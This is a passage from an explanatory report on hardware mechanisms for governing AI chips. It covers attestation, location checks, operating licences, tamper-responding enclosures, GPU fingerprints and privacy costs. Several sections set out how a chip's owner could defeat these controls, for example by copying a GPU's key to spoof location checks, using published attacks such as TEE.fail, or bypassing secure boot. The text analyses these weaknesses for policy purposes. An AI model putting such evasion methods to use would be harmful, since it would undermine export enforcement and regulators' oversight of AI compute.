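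The card's position limits what it can observe. A fast network card handles about 100 gigabytes a second, while an H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs and about 3,000 with its own memory, all without going through the card. The card can request data from the GPU's memory, but the request travels through other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the data that comes back. Hardware on the chip itself would have much more reliable access.

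That access requires more processing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting traffic on the link to the rest of the server would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power, encrypting the links between GPUs 3%, and encrypting all traffic to memory 11%. Dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. They roughly guess that the industry would tolerate the whole system raising data-centre costs by 1 to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulation demanded it and 20% with high-level political support. A finished system could cost more than that.

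Sealed hardware is also harder to repair. Putting a whole rack in one enclosure would be quicker to design than sealing each chip, but any failure inside would force the operator to open the enclosure or work around the broken part. Researchers found an annual replacement rate of 0.45% at one US supercomputing centre. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about a 28% chance of at least one GPU failing within a year.

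For an integrated design, Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and that the new generation would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the old one useless for frontier work. If Nvidia began in January 2027, the changeover would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. CNAS's separate estimate for hardened security features implies a date close to the later one. A retrofit could arrive sooner, but Petrie and Aarne's goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 was always ambitious. Even if a full programme had started when they published in April 2025, it would have finished between spring 2027 and spring 2029 by their own estimate of two to four years.

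### What exists so far

Reviewers rate most of these proposals as immature. Ansari (April 2026) places on-chip metering, proof of training and flexHEG in the third of four categories, "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. He cites Barnett and colleagues, who gave on-chip mechanisms a low readiness rating and found no functional prototypes. He rates workload classification higher, as deployable now where the operator cooperates.

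Engineers have built some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use, which are difficult to falsify without physically changing the hardware. This is a partial exception to the finding that no prototypes exist, since a power meter does far less than a sealed processor that can certify a training run. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also works on real GPUs, but the readings it depends on are not protected.

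The software version is closest to being ready for use. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, on signed records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software at start-up, and a second key signs the code and data that the developer loads afterwards. An auditor with the full logs can check that they match the signatures. These records help an honest developer prove what it did, but they don't reveal forbidden training on a machine that keeps no record.

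Ansari suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. This division is sensible because cloud companies are usually what CNAS calls minimally adversarial, but states may not be. Even the domestic version would need a signature on each reading and a counter that the server's administrator cannot reset. A regulator could not add either to Nvidia's GPUs without the company's help, because they run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

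## Operating licences and remote disabling

The owner of a diverted chip can avoid attestation and location checks by stopping the chip from reporting, and the chip will keep computing. An operating licence prevents this because a chip that receives no new licence stops or slows down.

People often call an operating licence a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund, defending location checks against the same charge, uses the term for something that allows remote deactivation. A licence needs no remote command, because the chip stops running if the issuer declines to sign the next licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) compares this to a dead man's switch, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The result is much the same for the buyer, because someone else still decides whether the chip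 keeps running.

### Expiry dates and usage allowances

A licence is a small file that an issuer, such as a regulator, signs for one chip. CNAS compares it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and notes that some companies already license hardware this way.

The licence can expire on a set date or after a certain amount of use. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, described a dated version in a talk to AI safety researchers, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025). The owner would renew the licence about every six months. Each time the chip started, it would compare the expiry date with a trusted timer, which Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain. If the chip checked only at start-up, though, an owner could keep it running past the expiry date by never restarting it.

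A chip can enforce a usage allowance without knowing the date. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposes counting clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Cycle counts are a poor measure of how much useful work a chip has done, but every AI chip can record them, and Petrie only wants to switch chips on or off. For finer control, Ansari reports that the research organisation RAND suggested adapting the H100's performance counters, which a server's administrator can currently reset, so that a licence could set their maximum values.

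### Licensing by firmware update

Petrie's 2024 design, which he calls offline licensing, relies on security features that many chips already have. They need signature checks on firmware, protection against rollback, and permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a stored licence. It accepts one only if the file names that chip, carries the regulator's valid signature and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
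2. It permanently records the number, so that the owner cannot use the file again, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.
4. If there is none, it shows an error and does no computing until the owner supplies one.

This takes up no extra chip area. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has the necessary features. He estimates that a proof of concept would take roughly three months to build, and a more robust version roughly six.

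The main hardware constraint may be the memory for used licences. Fuses are the safest place to record them, but Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip could accept a new licence about every 18 days over five years with 100 spare fuses, or about every three months with 20. Restarts use up fuses faster, because a chip loses the rest of its current allowance when it powers off. As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a new request at every start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but it could not restart until the regulator signed the request.

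A single flaw in the licence check could also undo the scheme on every chip that still accepted the faulty firmware.

Nvidia could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory, but existing owners would have to install an update that only restricts them. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would do little about chips already smuggled into China, because their owners could keep the old firmware.

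### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's 2025 design would replace a single licence check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among each AI chip's computing circuits. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right. It generates its own random number and prevents the operation until it receives a licence signed for that number. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

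Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, so each block needs just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 0.5% of its area. However, they could complicate the chip's physical layout, and they require a new generation of chips. Ansari considers the blocks vulnerable because they are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. For security, Petrie relies instead on the number of blocks and on each one storing only a public key, which leaves no secret to extract.

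One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that receive two licences a day. The issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and ten times as many if each chip had 10,000 blocks. The random numbers also have to leave the data centre. At 16 bytes each, 10,000 of them come to 160 kilobytes per chip. Petrie acknowledges that operators of air-gapped sites may worry about such messages carrying out secrets, which are easy to hide in random digits.

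The redundancy that hinders attackers also adds parts that can fail on honest owners' chips. If one block in a million wrongly rejected valid licences, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the techniques they use for other circuits. A design error common to all the blocks would be far worse, because a firmware update cannot change a circuit.

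### Limits on the links between chips

Bandwidth limits leave a chip running but prevent it from joining a large training cluster. In RAND's 2024 working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to chips outside the group. They were looking for ways to exempt chips from export controls, according to the paper's subtitle as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Rebuilding.tech's policy proposal, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, also lists fixed sets among possible conditions of sale.

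The idea depends on a difference between training and serving. In large training runs, many copies of a model process different data and exchange corrections to their weights after every step. Copies that answer customers' queries do not need to communicate with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, one set of corrections takes up 1.34 terabytes, and developers would normally exchange a set about every ten seconds. Sending one set over a link limited to one megabyte a second would take more than 15 days.

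Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Training smaller models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text queries produced about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second separated training from serving. They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and exchange corrections only occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, well above the limit.

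These results come from four GPUs, and setting the limit for a real data centre would be harder. A limit that is too low slows legitimate work. Loading a model onto the chips takes more than one megabyte a second, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes a second. Forbidden training remains possible if the limit is too high or if training methods improve enough. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave open whether a limit would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model rather than updating it.

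The prototype is monitoring software, so it takes up no chip area, but it runs on the owner's machines and its developers call it trivially spoofable. Enforcing the limit against an unwilling owner would require building it into the chip or the network hardware, and the developers don't estimate how much area that would take.

### What licences add to export enforcement

A smuggled chip is worth less if it will soon stop working. If a smuggler diverted a chip the day after a six-month renewal, the buyer would get six months' use from hardware that might otherwise run for five years. With the allowance in Petrie's example, the buyer would get about a week. Owners could extend this period by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators issue new ones only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

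Licences also cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, which location checks miss, because a chip that has no licence yet is of little use to whoever diverts it. A licensed chip does not need a network connection. The owner of an air-gapped data centre could email a list of chip identifiers to the regulator from another computer and carry the licences in on a drive. In the design with security blocks, the owner would first have to bring the random numbers out of the data centre.

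The regulator still has to find out that somebody has diverted the chip. Otherwise the shell company that bought it can keep applying for licences and forwarding them to Shenzhen. Licensing therefore depends on inspections or location checks to catch false applications, but it also makes those checks more useful. In the Malaysian case, a second inspection that found the racks empty could have led the regulator to stop renewals for all 2,400 chips.

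Foster also wants to use renewals to enforce other duties. A developer that stopped reporting its training runs would have to account for this when its licence was next due for renewal. The same approach might help with rented chips. A licence does not identify the tenant, but a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a data centre that broke the rule on remote access.

### Lockouts, lost keys and the power of the issuer

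Any failure between the issuer and the chip can stop work at a data centre that has broken no rules. In Petrie's design with security blocks, every allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so after an outage the operator could not resume work until the issuer had signed new licences for every block. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop the chips at once, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. The longer licences would not help chips that had restarted.

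Longer licences give honest owners more protection against technical faults at the issuer, but they give smugglers just as much extra time. A six-month licence would outlast almost any such fault, and would also let the buyer of a stolen cluster finish a 90-day training run before the chips stopped.

If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, nobody could sign new licences, and Petrie warns that the chips would be permanently disabled. He recommends encrypted backups in several places. If someone stole the key, they could sign as many licences as they liked, so the immediate effect would be to unlock chips rather than halt them. The firmware design lets the manufacturer replace a stolen key through an update. In the security blocks, the public key is a fixed part of the circuit, so Petrie suggests using a different key for each batch of chips to limit the damage.

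A thief could still use a stolen key to halt other people's chips, at least in the firmware design. The chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last one it used, so if it accepted a forged licence with a very high number, it would then reject every genuine one as out of date. The thief would need a way to deliver the forgery, and could do it by breaking into the manufacturers' servers if manufacturers distributed licences from them, as Petrie suggests.

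Even a system that worked perfectly would give the issuer power over every buyer. Petrie sees an advantage in letting regulators delay licences broadly if an AI system proved to have very dangerous capabilities. The same power would let a government threaten another country's data centres during a trade dispute, and Chinese regulators have already raised fears of kill switches in Nvidia's chips. CNAS points out that governments could require the hardware now and leave it unused until they needed it, but foreign buyers would still have to plan for its use. Petrie thinks the manufacturer would be a poor issuer too, because it has a commercial interest in not refusing its customers.

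### Requiring several signatures

Petrie and Foster both propose dividing the authority to issue licences. In Foster's example, six countries that control key parts of the chip supply chain would each hold a key, and any four could issue a licence together. He argues that the rest of the free world would not accept the US president deciding alone, and that a shared system would also survive the loss of one member, such as Taiwan in a war.

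If four of six governments must sign each licence, a thief would need four keys to forge one. No single government could shut down a data centre, because the other five could still renew its licence, but any three could block renewal. In general, if *k* of *n* parties must sign, forgery takes *k* keys and blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Raising *k* therefore makes forgery harder but lockouts easier. If all six had to sign, each would have a veto.

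The gain in reliability could be large. Suppose each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and a separate 1% chance of being lost. The chance of losing three or more of the six keys, which would stop all renewals, would be about 1 in 50,000. The chance of thieves getting at least four would be about 1 in 7 million. These figures assume that the failures are independent, but if all six countries stored their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose them all.

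Shared signing does not fix a faulty licence check on the chip. It also gives no vote to countries outside the group, so Malaysia would depend on six governments instead of one. The firmware design has a more basic weakness, because the public keys that the chip accepts are part of the firmware, which the manufacturer alone signs. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing key could release a version that accepted a single government's signature, and owners could not refuse it under CNAS's rule that chips must run current firmware. A credible agreement would have to require either that several parties approve firmware as well as licences, or that the public keys be built into the circuit.

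### Foster's plan for a licensing bill

Foster has wanted mandatory licences since at least 2025, when Reuters reported that his planned legislation would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and members of both parties introduced that May, was narrower. Foster says it would require chips to prove their location but would only require a study of time-limited licences. The draft avoided mandatory kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, Eastland reported in December 2026 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

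Foster plans to introduce a stricter measure in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to the news site Infobae, which cited *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. The report does not name an issuer or give a renewal period. Foster may favour the six-month term and the four-of-six rule from his 2025 talk, but the bill may not include them.

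Foster also raised a problem in that talk that he had not fully resolved. Licensing works only if owners cannot bypass secure boot, and he found Nvidia's public documents ambiguous about a debug mode that appears to allow this. He said exported chips could not be allowed to have such a mode, and thought Nvidia could probably remove it by changing the firmware.

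## Security when the attacker holds the chip

The debug mode that worries Foster would be most useful to the chip's owner. Most security hardware protects owners from outsiders, such as thieves, hackers or a prying cloud company, but in on-chip governance the owner may be the adversary. An owner can take the chip to a private laboratory, attempt an attack as often as they like, and wait years for someone to publish a better one.

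Chip makers and researchers mostly design for easier cases than an attacker with full physical control of the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode should resist, but exclude sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues' study excludes attacks that open the chip's package. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for certifying facts about AI models, excludes all physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another. The alleged use of replicas in the Supermicro case resembled such a swap.

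These exclusions are reasonable for a hospital that rents GPUs from a large cloud company. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of a company that relies on trusted hardware. But the guards work for the operator, so they don't protect a regulator if the operator attacks the chips.

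### What a copied key allows

Suppose a smuggler extracts the private key from an H100 in Kuala Lumpur without damaging the chip, copies the key to an ordinary server in the same building, and ships the H100 to Shenzhen. The server can now answer every challenge as if it were the chip. Its signature matches Nvidia's certificate. It can report that it runs approved firmware, because Nvidia publishes the expected measurements. Its replies reach the landmark on time, because the server is in Kuala Lumpur. If the regulator asks how much computing the chip has done, the server can sign any number.

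Identity, location and usage reports all fail together if a smuggler copies a chip's key, because they depend on only one chip having it. More landmarks or more frequent checks would not help. Even an inspector who asks a powered-on machine to attest could be fooled if the smuggler has hidden the copied key inside a replica. The inspector would need evidence that does not depend on the key, such as a test of whether the machine can do an H100's work.

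Operating licences are somewhat more secure, because the chip holds no secret that would let a thief forge one. But the smuggler can use the copied key to convince the issuer that the chip is still in Malaysia, and keep receiving genuine licences for it.

This scheme works only if the chip survives having its key extracted. Otherwise, the smuggler has a key but no chip to hide. An attacker might still find it worthwhile to destroy a few chips to learn how to extract keys from others without damaging them.

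### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three physical attacks on the trusted execution environments of server CPUs. The equipment cost less than $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. Both attacks worked on older servers. The third, TEE.fail, also worked on the latest generation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

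The researchers obtained keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. These keys are used to certify attestation reports, so the researchers could sign reports for protected environments that did not exist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD server. Accounts of how long TEE.fail takes range from three to fifteen minutes. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which would be an obstacle for an intruder but not for the server's owner.

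TEE.fail bypassed Nvidia's GPU attestation indirectly, by forging the CPU's report on the virtual machine that controls the GPU. With the forged report, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as coming from their own GPU. They then ran AI workloads with no protection while passing Nvidia's check.

TEE.fail did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, so a location check that times a signature made by the GPU itself should survive the attack. Training records that depend on the CPU's trusted environment, such as the ones EQTY Lab is developing, are much more exposed. Petrie and Aarne warned in April 2025 that such software was probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, and TEE.fail showed six months later that the attacker did not need to be very sophisticated.

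Neither CPU maker offered a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update cannot change the part of its current CPUs that the attack exploits, so the weakness will remain for as long as those CPUs are in use.

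Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers can reply that they never promised protection against physical access, and their documents support them. Who is right matters less to a regulator than the fact that the makers have now said publicly that they will not defend these products against the person holding them.

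A software-only attack reported in May 2026 is in some ways more serious because it needs no special equipment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how the attack extracts a root secret from the security processor in AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. The chips use this secret to derive the key that signs their attestation reports. The secret is stored in fuses, so an update cannot replace it. A chip could therefore prove that its firmware was current while someone else held a copy of its secret.

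AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released updates in December 2025 for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor. Such an update can prevent later thefts but cannot recover a secret that has already been taken, and the same would be true of the secret in an H100's fuses.

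Chuang and colleagues write that users of trusted hardware appear to be turning to location checks and lists of approved machines since the disclosure of TEE.fail. That may work for a company choosing where to run its software. The remedy is circular for AI chips, because the location check is reliable only if nobody has copied the chip's key.

### Unique keys and revocation

Since each GPU has its own key, stealing one key exposes only one chip. How much this helps depends on the time and money each theft takes. The Malaysian shell company had 2,400 chips. If someone found a way to extract a GPU's key in 15 minutes, one technician working 40 hours a week could copy all 2,400 keys in 15 weeks. If each key instead took a week in a well-equipped laboratory, copying them all there would take 46 years. No published result shows which case is closer to the truth for Nvidia's GPUs.

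Unique device keys also lose much of their value if the devices share another secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one computer on Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all store the same master key. They used it to obtain the master key, which let them read data protected by the whole network. The encryption that Petrie and Aarne propose for clusters of AI chips has a milder version of this problem. Each chip gives its partners a shared key, so an attacker who breaks into one chip can read its partners' messages and impersonate those partners.

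Manufacturers sometimes use shared keys too. In March 2026 a researcher said he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from an Intel platform called Gemini Lake. Intel (2026) replied that the work appeared to extend earlier research, and that the researcher had tested improperly configured machines that lacked current fixes. This is a fair answer for ordinary customers, who can install the fixes, but an owner who wants to break into a chip can choose not to install them.

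Nvidia can revoke a stolen key's certificate only if it learns of the theft, and a careful thief leaves few signs. The registry might record a small change in the chip's response time, or police might find the chip in another country. If researchers published an attack that worked on every H100, Nvidia could revoke all H100 certificates, but then honest owners' chips would fail the checks too.

Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, a way for machines to recover after a theft. The operator of a data centre signs a statement that it controls a particular server. If the operator resets the server, the server gets a new identity and endorsements of the old one no longer count. The tools had not shipped when *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared. An equivalent for today's GPUs would be harder to build because their permanent identity is in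 fuses. It would also rely on the operator's honesty, which a regulator might assume of Microsoft but not of a new company in Malaysia.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a seal or a casing with a pattern that nobody can reproduce, shows an inspector whether someone has opened it. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors that detect the intrusion, and it immediately erases keys or permanently disables the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. A guarantee about how a chip will behave in future needs a response that destroys the chip, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught would ignore a broken seal.

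Erasing the keys would not stop such an owner either, unless the chip needs them to run. A designer could encrypt the firmware with a key that the enclosure destroys when someone breaks in. But Petrie and Aarne point out that if every chip runs the same firmware, an attacker would need to obtain it only once, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer.

Companies already sell tamper-responding enclosures for the small processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had defeated an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably compromise the best enclosures available. They could not estimate the cost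 per device, which would determine how many chips a state could unlock.

Those devices give off little heat, but a B200 can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could surround the plate too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. Engineers would still have to test both ideas on AI chips.

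Repair causes a second conflict, since the enclosure's sensors can't distinguish a technician opening it from an attacker. One answer is to seal in spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours and a failed one disrupts the routes between others. The sensors also need a battery so that they keep working when the owner cuts the power. False alarms would be expensive if they destroyed the chips. If one enclosure in 10,000 misfired each year, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose ten working chips a year.

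Tamper-evident enclosures avoid the battery and the risk of accidental destruction, but somebody has to inspect them. If an owner had opened 1,000 enclosures in a cluster of 100,000, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, they would need to examine about 600 for the same chance. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, and recommend combining several kinds of seal with continuous video. Random inspection works well against an owner who has tampered with many chips, but it would probably miss one who has opened only ten, and it is impossible if the owner refuses to let inspectors in.

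### Hardware fingerprints

A hardware fingerprint leaves no stored key to steal, because it identifies a chip by the tiny variations that manufacturing leaves in its circuits.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel describe a fingerprint that needs only software. The GPU's processing blocks race to read a shared counter, and each block adds one as it reads. The numbers they read give their order of arrival, which differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a random number, called a seed, that determines which thread (a single sequence of instructions) in each block takes part and how long it waits. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

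Before a chip is sold, the manufacturer would run the program on it with many seeds and record each result as a fingerprint. Later, a landmark server would send the chip one of those seeds, time the reply, and compare it with the recorded fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 rented H200s. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the recorded fingerprints and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

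This is a good result for a first test, especially as all the GPUs were the same model. But an error rate of 1.5%, which the interval allows, would produce 1,500 mistakes in one check of 100,000 chips. The runs also came from only 24 chips, or 276 possible pairs, so the test could easily have missed two chips that happen to look alike. A smuggler with thousands of H200s could search for such a pair. The verifier's task would be easier in practice than in the experiment, because it would already know which chip is supposed to answer. It would still need a cutoff for how close a match must be, and choosing the right one requires data from many more chips.

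The running time is a more immediate problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes only about 19 milliseconds to travel through fibre from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan and back. An owner could hide that delay by making the program run 0.7% faster. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an adversary might optimise the program or overclock the chip (run it above its rated speed). A much shorter fingerprint would reduce the problem, but it would have to remain accurate.

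Registration also takes time. Checking a chip once a day for five years would use 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed, the manufacturer would spend nearly 12 hours fingerprinting each chip before selling it. The recorded answers would also have to be kept secret, since anyone who stole the database could imitate every chip in it. But the verifier would hold that database, rather than the chip's owner.

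Tee and Happel did not test whether the fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes or years of use. Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence on stability from a different fingerprint, based on how long each processing block takes to reach different parts of memory. On one consumer GPU, an RTX 5090, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. Their program also distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different models, with 170 and 188 processing blocks, so telling them apart is much easier than telling two H200s apart. Alpay and Alpay describe their guarantee as "not tamper-proof", because the host can cut the power or refuse to run the program.

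The hardest thing to establish is that nobody can produce a chip's fingerprint by simulating the chip. Tee and Happel developed their program by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish the inner workings of its GPUs. They suggest preparing several programs and holding some back, so that an attacker who has defeated one cannot know which will come next. For now, a fingerprint would be most useful as a second check on a chip that also signs with its key, for example during an inspection, where a few seconds of running time do not matter. It could not replace the key altogether, because it does not show what firmware the chip is running or authenticate a usage report.

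### Flaws in the added code

A reporting function can also make honest owners less secure. It has to accept messages from outside the data centre, and the code that handles them may run on a processor with access to the whole chip, including the memory that holds a company's model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that Nvidia's GPU System Processor, which has this access, could host such code. A programming error in that code might let an outsider steal the model or interfere with a training run.

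Security components have had flaws of this kind before. A Trusted Platform Module is a standard component that stores keys and measures a computer's software at start-up. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes an error in the sample code that the standards group supplies to manufacturers. An ordinary program could exploit it to read data stored in the module or possibly stop the module working. AMD believed its products were affected. If many chip makers adopted the same reporting code, they could also inherit the same mistake.

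Gu and colleagues point out that connecting the CPU's protected environment to the GPU's gives attackers more targets. The virtual machine that controls the GPU holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and has full privileges to configure it. An outsider who broke into the virtual machine would therefore not need to attack the GPU's own defences.

The added risk depends on how much the function does. Hopper and later GPUs already sign attestation reports, so a location check that only requires a timed signature would add little new code to the chip. The owner's server could open the connection to the landmark, so the data centre would not have to admit unexpected messages. A guarantee processor that reads the chip's memory and can halt its work is far more dangerous if someone takes it over. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design, installing three such processors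 from different manufacturers, and acting only when two agree, but they caution that each extra processor might give a saboteur another way to disrupt the chip. Since the encryption also protects models from theft, a careful design might still leave an honest owner safer overall.

### Which mechanisms suit which adversaries

Most of these mechanisms have had no published trial on AI chips against a determined attacker, so the ratings below are judgements from the available evidence. The ratings assume that the regulator has a chip registry and follows up on failed checks.

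| Mechanism | Minimally adversarial: spends little, fears exposure | Covertly adversarial: spends heavily to stay hidden | Openly adversarial: does not mind detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with today's GPU keys | Adequate | Useful until someone can copy GPU keys cheaply | Weak |
| Location check by signal delay | Adequate | Useful while the key stays secret | Weak, because the owner can ignore it |
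| Usage counters on today's GPUs | Adequate if the cloud provider cooperates | Weak, because an administrator can alter them | None |
| Random inspection with tamper-evident seals | More than most cases need | Strong against tampering with many chips | None if the owner refuses entry |
| Hardware fingerprint | Unnecessary | Promising second check, unproven at scale | Weak, because the owner need not run it |
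| Firmware operating licence | Adequate | Useful if inspections catch false applications | Lasts until the owner bypasses secure boot |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-responding enclosure | More than most cases need | Potentially strong, but not yet built | Raises the cost, but a state could probably defeat it |

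## Privacy, backdoors and the trust of foreign buyers

Most owners of AI chips have never smuggled chips, but they may still object to hardware that reports to someone else. The reports could reveal business secrets, and hackers could use the reporting function to break in. Owners outside the United States also worry that a foreign government would have some authority over data centres they paid for.

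### What the reports give away

A chip registry shows how much computing power a company owns and which sites house it. Location checks also show when new chips start up, so a rival who saw the results could follow an expansion as it happened. CAIS Action Fund, which supports location checks, acknowledges that power readings could reveal when a company trains its models. At a cloud company, a sudden fall in activity on several thousand chips might mean that a large customer has left.

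Usage counts reveal the most. In the earlier example of a 90-day run on 20,000 H100s, a competitor who saw the regulator's total of 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations could estimate the size of the upcoming model.

O'Gara and colleagues worry that leaks could speed up AI development at the expense of safety. A developer could copy a rival's breakthrough, and one that fell behind might cut corners to catch up. Even the fear of leaks could have this effect. Governments and armed forces also use AI chips, and their secrets are more sensitive still. Collecting data from the chips could cause harm even if the monitoring agency never misused it, because any large collection would attract hackers and spies. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that a tracking system could broadcast sensitive locations instead of protecting them.

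Supporters reply that chip companies already collect far more invasive data than a location check would. CAIS Action Fund points out that operators record the power use and temperature of each GPU, and that Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers. A location check would add little for a company that already shares these readings with Nvidia, but a company that has kept them to itself would be disclosing data about its chips for the first time.

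According to CAIS Action Fund, the proposed Chip Security Act would leave location data with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how exported chips are used and collect data from exporters. Officials might therefore be able to request the records even without a live feed. Leaving the data with the chip maker also has a drawback, because Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI use Nvidia's chips while designing their own, and they may not want Nvidia to know how many of its chips they run, or where.

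### Ways to disclose less

Designers can shrink a report in several ways, but someone always learns something from it.

| Approach | What it keeps private | What it still discloses | Who learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse answer, such as "not in a restricted country" | The site's address | That the chip is switched on and connected | The regulator; the landmark's operator also sees the round-trip time and network address |
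| Report that the owner releases | Anything the owner leaves out | The contents of the report, or the owner's refusal | The regulator and anyone it shares the report with |
| Open-source monitoring program | Anything the program does not collect | All the readings it sends | The company that runs the receiving service |
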